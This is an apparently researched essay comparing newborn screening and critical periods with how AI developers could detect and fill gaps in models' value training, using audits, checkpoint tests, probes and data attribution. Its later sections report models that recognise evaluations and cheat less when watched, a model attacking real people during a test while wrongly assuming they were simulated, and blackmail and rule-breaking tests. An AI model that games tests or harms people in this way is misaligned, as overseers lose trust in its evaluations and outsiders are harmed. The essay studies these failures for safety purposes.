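The models in these experiments had at most 7 billion weights, and most of the evidence about their values comes from multiple-choice questions. Models this small can't manage a company's email well enough to be tested on whether they would resort to blackmail. Even their multiple-choice answers are unreliable. When Minder and colleagues asked their models to answer with a letter, the models picked the first option about 95% of the time, whatever it contained. The researchers corrected for this by presenting each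 question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and combining the probabilities the model gave each option. A "choice" here may therefore be a small difference in probability that would never show in a conversation. When the models could write freely, they often hedged or refused to choose.

The dilemmas were also poorly labelled. An audit of the original dataset judged only 43% of the tags for risky behaviour to be clearly correct. Minder and colleagues used only dilemmas with correct labels, but the models ranked the same when they included the rest.

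A more serious problem is that these comparisons generally rely on one training run per version. The published margins of error mostly reflect variation between questions, wordings or sampled replies, not variation between repeated training runs. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain differences as large as 45% against 9%, but it could explain a reversal such as the benefit of early bad examples.

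Good scores on these questions also don't require special pretraining. Tice and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an openly available model with 7 billion weights that had never seen their documents. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action about 8% of the time, compared with 7% for the best of their own models. OLMo 2 is more capable and was trained differently, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods. But it shows that the good documents, though helpful, aren't necessary for a model to score nearly as well.

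Minder and colleagues say the effect at the scale of the leading models is an open question. It could be larger if the growth they saw continues, or it could disappear because leading developers use far more post-training, including reinforcement learning, which these experiments left out.

### Drifting back to pretraining

Later training might also fail because its effects don't last. Jiaming Ji and colleagues argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) that models tend to return to the habits of pretraining, which Tice and colleagues call "alignment elasticity". As *Beyond Safe Data* summarises the theory, further training disturbs what a model learned from a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as post-training, further training would disturb what the model learned in pretraining only about a thousandth as much as what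 it learned in post-training, so the behaviour learned in post-training would fade long before the habits of pretraining.

Minder and colleagues ran a similar test, training their finished models on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. All of the models got worse on the constitution questions and the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still scored higher than the others. By the definition used here, their values had not fully set, since a moderate amount of unrelated training still changed them. Refusals were much more fragile. The models complied with about 2% of plainly harmful requests before the chemistry training and 20 to 60% afterwards, and early reflections gave no clear protection against this. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage to both values and refusals, so developers who know about the problem can largely avoid it with a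 small amount of extra data.

In theory, early reflections should have protected both values and refusals, so the theory fits the values in this experiment better than the refusals. It also doesn't easily explain why a model trained on 5.5 billion tokens about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining was better behaved after post-training than a model trained on none. Tice and colleagues report that the effects of their documents survived further training on unrelated skills, but that the good documents didn't prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it behave badly in general.

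In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues found that models kept giving safety verdicts for longer if they had started learning to do so in pretraining. When the researchers trained the models on harmful replies, those that had learned the verdicts only in post-training soon stopped giving them. Models that had also practised in pretraining complied with only 7% of harmful requests when the researchers took two precautions, but with almost 80% when they didn't. The precautions were mixing some of the original safety examples into the new training and prompting the model to begin each reply with a verdict. A company can take them only if it controls the model.

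## How to find a missing input before values set

Developers can supply a missing input only if they notice it is missing, preferably before the value that depends on it has set. Doctors face a similar problem with newborn babies, because a deaf baby behaves much like a hearing one. Hospitals in many countries now check almost every baby's hearing and eyes instead of waiting for symptoms.

### Hearing tests in the first month

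A newborn hearing test plays soft sounds into the baby's ear and records the response of the inner ear or the brain. It takes a few minutes, and the baby can sleep through it. American guidelines call for this test by one month of age, a diagnosis by three months and early intervention by six months. Early intervention may include hearing aids or lessons that help the family communicate with the child. The *2022 Summary of National CDC EHDI Data*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, shows how many babies met each deadline.

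| Step | Deadline | Share on time |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test | 1 month | 95.6% of all babies |
| Diagnosis | 3 months | 39.9% of babies who needed a full assessment |
| Early intervention | 6 months | 40.9% of babies found to be deaf or hard of hearing |

Follow-up is the weak part of the programme. States lost track of 34% of the babies who needed a diagnosis, although some of these may have had one that nobody reported. False alarms are also common. Of the babies who got a diagnosis, about 83% had normal hearing or only a temporary loss. These false alarms are tolerable because the first test is cheap and a more accurate one follows it.

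*Early Hearing Detection and Vocabulary of Children With Hearing Loss* (Yoshinaga-Itano, Sedey and colleagues, 2017) examined whether meeting the deadlines helped 448 children, aged 8 to 39 months, with hearing loss in both ears. Parents marked the words their child could say or sign, and the researchers converted the total into a score, where 100 was typical for the child's age. Children who had met all three deadlines scored 12 points higher than the others. Meeting the diagnosis deadline but missing the intervention deadline brought no detectable benefit.

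Parents who keep early appointments may also help their children in other ways, so meeting the deadlines may not explain all of the advantage. But the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the hearing loss, the mother's education and several other factors. Even with early help, a considerable gap remained. Children who met the deadlines and had no other disability averaged 82, and more than a third scored below 75.

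Children with a deaf or hard-of-hearing parent also had larger vocabularies, perhaps because some of these parents already signed fluently. If so, the expected input is a language the child can perceive, whether spoken or signed.

*Spoken Expressive Vocabulary in 2-Year-Old Children with Hearing Loss* found that two-year-olds in Victoria, Australia, had larger vocabularies if they got help by three months of age than if they got it at six months or later. The evidence for lasting benefits is weaker. *Language Outcomes in Deaf or Hard of Hearing Teenagers* studied 60 teenagers and found no significant overall advantage for those diagnosed by nine months. The differences did favour early diagnosis, and among the 48 without cochlear implants, those diagnosed early understood language significantly better. But the sample was small, and nine months is a loose definition of "early".

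### Eye checks and cataract surgery

British babies should have an eye check within 72 hours of birth and another at six to eight weeks. The examiner shines a light into each eye, and a missing red reflection can reveal a cataract. *Cataract management in children* (Self, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that this check is fairly poor at finding cataracts. In a Cambridge study of 33 children who needed cataract surgery before the age of three, doctors had referred only 10 because of an abnormal result. Some of the others may have developed cataracts later.

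The schedule is also too slow. A baby who fails the second check should see a specialist by 11 weeks of age, but surgery for dense cataracts works best by about eight weeks.

Researchers disagree about how quickly the chance of good sight declines when cataract surgery is delayed. According to *Visual outcomes of dense pediatric cataract surgery in eastern China*, Birch found that every three weeks of delay in the first 14 weeks of life reduced vision by about one line on an eye chart, while further delay up to 31 weeks made little difference. Other studies that Self and colleagues review put the cut-off between three and eight weeks, or found none.

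*Long-Term Visual Acuity in Young Children After Lensectomy for Congenital Cataract* (Glänzer, Dalbah and colleagues, 2026) followed 116 German patients and found no significant relationship between age at surgery and eyesight six years later. Surgeons may have operated first on the babies with the densest cataracts, who would probably have had the worst eyesight anyway, so the result doesn't show that delay is harmless.

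Very early surgery carries a risk of glaucoma, which can itself damage sight. In the German study, 10 of the 26 eyes (38%) that had surgery before the sixth week of life developed glaucoma, compared with 24% of all the eyes. British surgeons therefore usually wait until a baby is at least six weeks old, then aim to operate by eight weeks for a cataract in one eye or by ten weeks for cataracts in both. They can make this compromise without agreeing on exactly when the critical period ends.

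### Four conditions for screening

Doctors can screen for deafness and cataracts because they know which input is missing and roughly when it matters, and they have a cheap test and a remedy. Screening helps only when all four conditions are met. The children who were diagnosed on time but helped too late gained no measurable vocabulary from the early diagnosis.

Most of the conditions are not met for children's values. The Bucharest trial did not establish which input concern for others depends on, or when that input matters most. No test in infancy can show whether a child will later care about others, and a questionnaire at age 12 comes too late to guide early care. A stable family is a partial remedy, and nobody should wait for a test before providing one, because a child in an institution needs a family for many other reasons.

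With AI systems, supplying the missing input is often the easiest part, because developers can write new training data, and a few million tokens have sometimes been enough. Testing a model costs much less than training it, though the results are less trustworthy than those of a hearing test. It is much harder to know which input is missing and how long developers have to supply it. But they can search everything the model has learned from, and no complete record like that exists of a child's experience.

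### Counting the informative examples

Suppose a company has trained an assistant to be honest, using only chat, and is about to give it an email account and a database. This example simplifies the gap in Claude 4's safety training and uses invented numbers. The developers want the assistant to avoid misleading anyone, but its training might instead have produced a narrower value of telling the truth to the user it is talking to.

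A coverage audit starts with a list of situations in which the assistant has to be honest. For each one, the developers write down what an assistant with the intended value would do and what one with the narrower value would do. They then count the training examples in which the two would behave differently.

| Situation | Training examples | Examples that separate the two values |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a user's question | 500,000 | 0 |
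| Advising a user who wants to mislead someone | 200 | 200 |
| Emailing someone on the user's behalf | 0 | 0 |
| Recording the results of its own work | 0 | 0 |

The company has half a million examples of honesty, but only 200 that could teach the assistant to care about misleading people other than the user. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels made a large difference. The same share of this company's data would be about 10,000 examples, though other tasks may need more or fewer.

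Nobody can read half a million conversations, so the developers would probably read a random sample. If 2% of the examples were informative, the chance of finding none in a sample of 150 would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that the share is below 2%. To rule out a share of 0.1% with the same confidence, they would need to read about 3,000 and find none. A language model could sort the whole set instead, but it might miss the same distinctions that the developers did.

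If the developers sorted examples only by whether they included tools, they would find the gap but might think that only examples with tools could fill it. But Kutasov and colleagues got one of their best repairs from advice given entirely in chat. The table suggests this may have worked because a request for help in misleading a colleague, for example, gives the assistant a chance to show concern for a person outside the conversation, even without tools.

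An audit can compare only the values somebody has thought of. The assistant might have learned a third value, such as avoiding statements the user could easily check, and a table comparing only two values would not reveal it.

### Where equally good models disagree

Another method needs no list of rival values. The company could repeat the honesty training eight times, changing only the order of the examples and other random details. All eight assistants might be equally honest in chats kept out of their training. The developers would then give the assistants a large, varied set of tasks that involve tools and look for those on which the assistants behave differently.

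Developers would not need to know the right answer in advance. Eight assistants form 28 pairs. If four of them email a customer that a late order has already shipped and the other four admit the delay, 16 pairs disagree. If they split seven to one, seven pairs disagree, and if all eight agree, none do. Developers can rank thousands of tasks by the number of disagreeing pairs and read only those at the top. The training left the answer open in these tasks, so they are good places to add examples.

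With this method, the assistants may all be wrong in the same way, because they share a pretrained model and therefore many of the same tendencies. In the maze experiment where the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old goal, it chose colour 89% of the time, so a handful of similar agents could easily have agreed. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. If one training run in ten produced the narrower value, all eight assistants would have the intended value about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Reducing the chance of missing the narrower value to about 5% would take 29 runs.

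Developers can look for disagreement more efficiently by deliberately making the models differ. In the cheese experiment, documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences had this effect. The company could do the same with honesty. It would first train one copy on documents that describe honesty as a duty to the user, and another on documents that describe it as a refusal to mislead anyone. Both copies would then get the same chat training.

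If the copies still disagree about the late order, the chat data are too weak to overcome the models' earlier training. If they agree, the result is somewhat reassuring, but only about these two values. This version therefore loses some of the method's main advantage, which is that developers don't have to name the rival values.

### Withholding more than one input

An audit shows which examples are missing, and disagreement shows where their absence might matter, but neither proves that adding particular examples would help. The company needs a withholding experiment to test that, and it could run one on small models before spending money on a large one. Suppose it trains four versions and measures how often each acts dishonestly when given tools.

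| Honesty training | Dishonest actions with tools |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 20% |
| Ordinary chat and examples with tools | 4% |
| Ordinary chat and advice about dilemmas | 4% |
| All three | 3% |

The tool examples and the advice can each stand in for the other, so the usual design, which removes one input at a time from the complete training data, would be misleading here. Removing either one alone raises dishonesty from 3% to 4%. The developers might conclude that neither matters much and drop both, which would raise it to 20%. The two cues that people seem to use to recognise siblings may substitute for each other in a similar way.

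Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical. With ten possible inputs, removing one at a time takes 11 models, including one trained with all ten, but testing every combination takes 1,024. Tice and colleagues spent about $35,000 on each model, so 1,024 models would cost about $36 million. A cheaper approach is to remove inputs in groups, then divide up only the groups whose removal does harm.

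Small models are also an imperfect guide to large ones. They may be too weak to use tools, and results from them may understate the benefit of early data. An effect found in a small model gives the company a reason to act, but the lack of one is less informative.

### Testing a model while it is still training

Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. They can test these copies like finished models without disturbing the training. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude 4 was the first Claude family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. Anthropic found that the models misbehaved in ethical dilemmas and had several other problems. For instance, they had become more willing to follow harmful instructions from the companies deploying them and easier to trick into breaking their rules.

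Of the practices AI developers report in the sources discussed here, this is the closest to newborn screening. Anthropic found real problems this way, but it did not at first know their cause, and its broader repairs came only with later models. As with hearing tests, finding a problem early helps only if a remedy follows in time.

The company in the example could give each checkpoint a simulated database and a task that is bound to fail, then check whether it records the failure. One honest record would be weak evidence. Even 100 honest records would rule out only falsification rates above about 3%, with about 95% confidence, because a model that falsifies the record 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never doing so in 100 trials.

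Pretraining checkpoints pose a different problem, because a value may not show until after post-training. For example, someone who tested only the pretrained models of Minder and colleagues would have concluded that the early reflections had failed. A sensible precaution is to copy each checkpoint, give the copy a short, standard course of post-training, and then test the copy.

Developers can also look inside a checkpoint with a linear probe. The network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe is a simple classifier that calculates

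score = *w* · *h* + *b*

and gives one label to positive scores and another to negative ones. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, so if the probe succeeds, the information was already present in the network in a simple form. Sam and colleagues used this method to measure how cleanly their models separated safe from harmful text. GPT-4o-mini rated the text, and the probes learned to predict its ratings from the activity in each model's last layer.

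A probe could help show whether the honest assistant lacks a value or lacks knowledge. If the probe distinguishes true database entries from false ones as well as it does in chat, but the assistant still writes false entries, the assistant probably represents the difference and doesn't act on it. If the probe fails on database entries, the assistant may not recognise that an entry is a claim. In the first case the assistant needs training on motives and reasons, and in the second it needs examples that explain what the database is for.

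But a probe cannot show that a model cares about what it represents. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, the models that did best on the probes were not the safest in ordinary use. Models given safety material from the beginning of pretraining refused fewer harmless requests, but those first given it after 20% or 60% of training were more resistant to strings of text optimised to break their safety training. A company that relied on one of these tests could easily choose the wrong starting point.

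### Tracing the influence of data at each stage

Checkpoint tests show when a disposition appears, but not which data produced it. *Stagewise data attribution* tries to estimate this. Its basic calculation uses the fact that training on a document shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error on it. If *B* is a measure of some behaviour, such as the probability of recording a failure honestly, the change in *B* from one step on document *z* is approximately

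change in *B* ≈ −*η* × (∇*B* · ∇*L*(*z*))

Here *η* is the learning rate, ∇*L*(*z*) is how the error on the document changes with each weight, and ∇*B* is how the behaviour changes with each weight.

Suppose a network has only two weights, a learning rate of 0.01, and ∇*L*(*z*) = (2, −1). If ∇*B* is (−1, 1) early in training, the dot product is −2 − 1 = −3, so training on the document raises honesty by about 0.03. If ∇*B* is (1, 2) later, the dot product is 2 − 2 = 0, and the same document has no effect. Repeating this calculation at many checkpoints shows roughly when each kind of document matters.

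The related field of *developmental interpretability* studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, which could help show where one stage ends and another begins. An early signal of this kind is the Fisher information that Achille and colleagues measured, which peaked at about the time their image networks were most sensitive to blur. If developers had a reliable signal like this for values, they would know when to test and when to intervene.

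Attribution cannot trace the influence of a document that is not in the training data. Developers can instead write a candidate document and calculate what effect it would have had at each checkpoint. The result is approximate because it treats each step separately, and so misses how an early step can change what the model learns from everything that follows. For persona binding, this delayed effect may be the most important one. Removing documents and training again is slower, but it measures the delayed effects too.

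### Finding problems nobody thought of

All these methods depend partly on knowing what to look for. A company that has never considered honesty in databases will not audit its data for it, test for it or train a probe to detect it.

Screening can begin with a symptom, however, as it did with Claude 4. Automated audits, in which one model tests another in a wide range of situations, can reveal symptoms even when developers have no theory about the cause. Comparing equally good models requires even less foresight, because developers only have to supply varied tasks. Neither method will find a problem in a situation that no person or model includes in the tests.

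### Keeping some tests out of training

After a model fails a test, training it on similar cases until it passes can stop the test from detecting the wider problem without solving it, as with the blackmail test.

Training a model on cases similar to those in a test can make a pass much weaker evidence that the model has the intended value. Suppose the developers think there is a 50% chance that the model has the value, and that models with it pass the test 95% of the time while models without it pass 10% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model has the value to about 90%. But if training on similar cases has taught models without the value to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability to only about 51%.

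Developers can preserve the warning by setting aside some tests and never training on anything like them. These tests should differ from the training data in format and subject as well as wording. They gradually become less useful if developers keep choosing whichever training method scores best on them, so developers would need to write new ones from time to time.

Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the test cases is sensible for a narrow fault, such as one trick that makes a model break its rules. The test then covers almost all of the fault, so passing it solves most of the problem. A test for a value is different because it covers only a sample of a much larger set of situations.

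### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a baby having a hearing test, a language model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. The Institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

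A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic has tried to measure the connection between the two by examining the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this method linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

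A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that the effect can be large. peralice took a task on which models tend to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Developers who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have seen about a fifth of its usual cheating. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task.

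Test recognition can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them a purpose for the evaluation changed their performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. A model's belief about a test's purpose may therefore affect its behaviour more than recognising that it is being tested.

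These results suggest that the company in the example could run its database test with and without an explicit label and report the difference. It could also compare test results with similar cases from real use, once it has them. And it could rely more on small models and early checkpoints, which are probably less able to recognise a test. It would have to check this, because they also differ from the finished model in other ways.

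Misconduct deserves attention even when a model recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

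Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their experiments support this, because the model's belief that nobody would suffer was clearly unreliable. However, Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that tests may overestimate the rate of misconduct in ordinary use. Developers can treat bad behaviour in a test as a reason to investigate without assuming that it will be equally common after release.

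### Acting without knowing when the window closes

Even a reliable test may come too late if nobody knows when a value will set. Developers could try to measure this by training copies of successive checkpoints on the same amount of remedial data at the same learning rate, then giving each copy the same post-training. If this cut dishonesty by 15 points in an early copy, 12 in a later one and only 2 in the last, the value would be getting harder to change.

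The answer might apply only to one value and one kind of remedy. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used copies in a similar way to measure how quickly their models could still learn Vietnamese, but a model that learns a language easily may not change its values as easily. A remedy that fails at a low learning rate might work at a higher one, so a developer should vary the rate before deciding that a value has set.

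Unlike doctors, developers who find a gap too late can return to an earlier checkpoint, add the missing data and repeat the training from there. Going back to a checkpoint saved after 60% of pretraining would mean repeating the other 40%. This is affordable for a small model but very expensive for a leading one, so it is worth testing often enough that developers never have to go back far.

They can also add value-related data early without knowing whether it is necessary, much as surgeons operate without knowing exactly when a baby's critical period ends. This may do little harm to a model's abilities. The model trained on Sam and colleagues' safety material from the beginning averaged 37.2% on seven tests of general ability, compared with 36.1% for the one that never had it. But early data can have other drawbacks, as early surgery does, so a company would still need to test its own timing.
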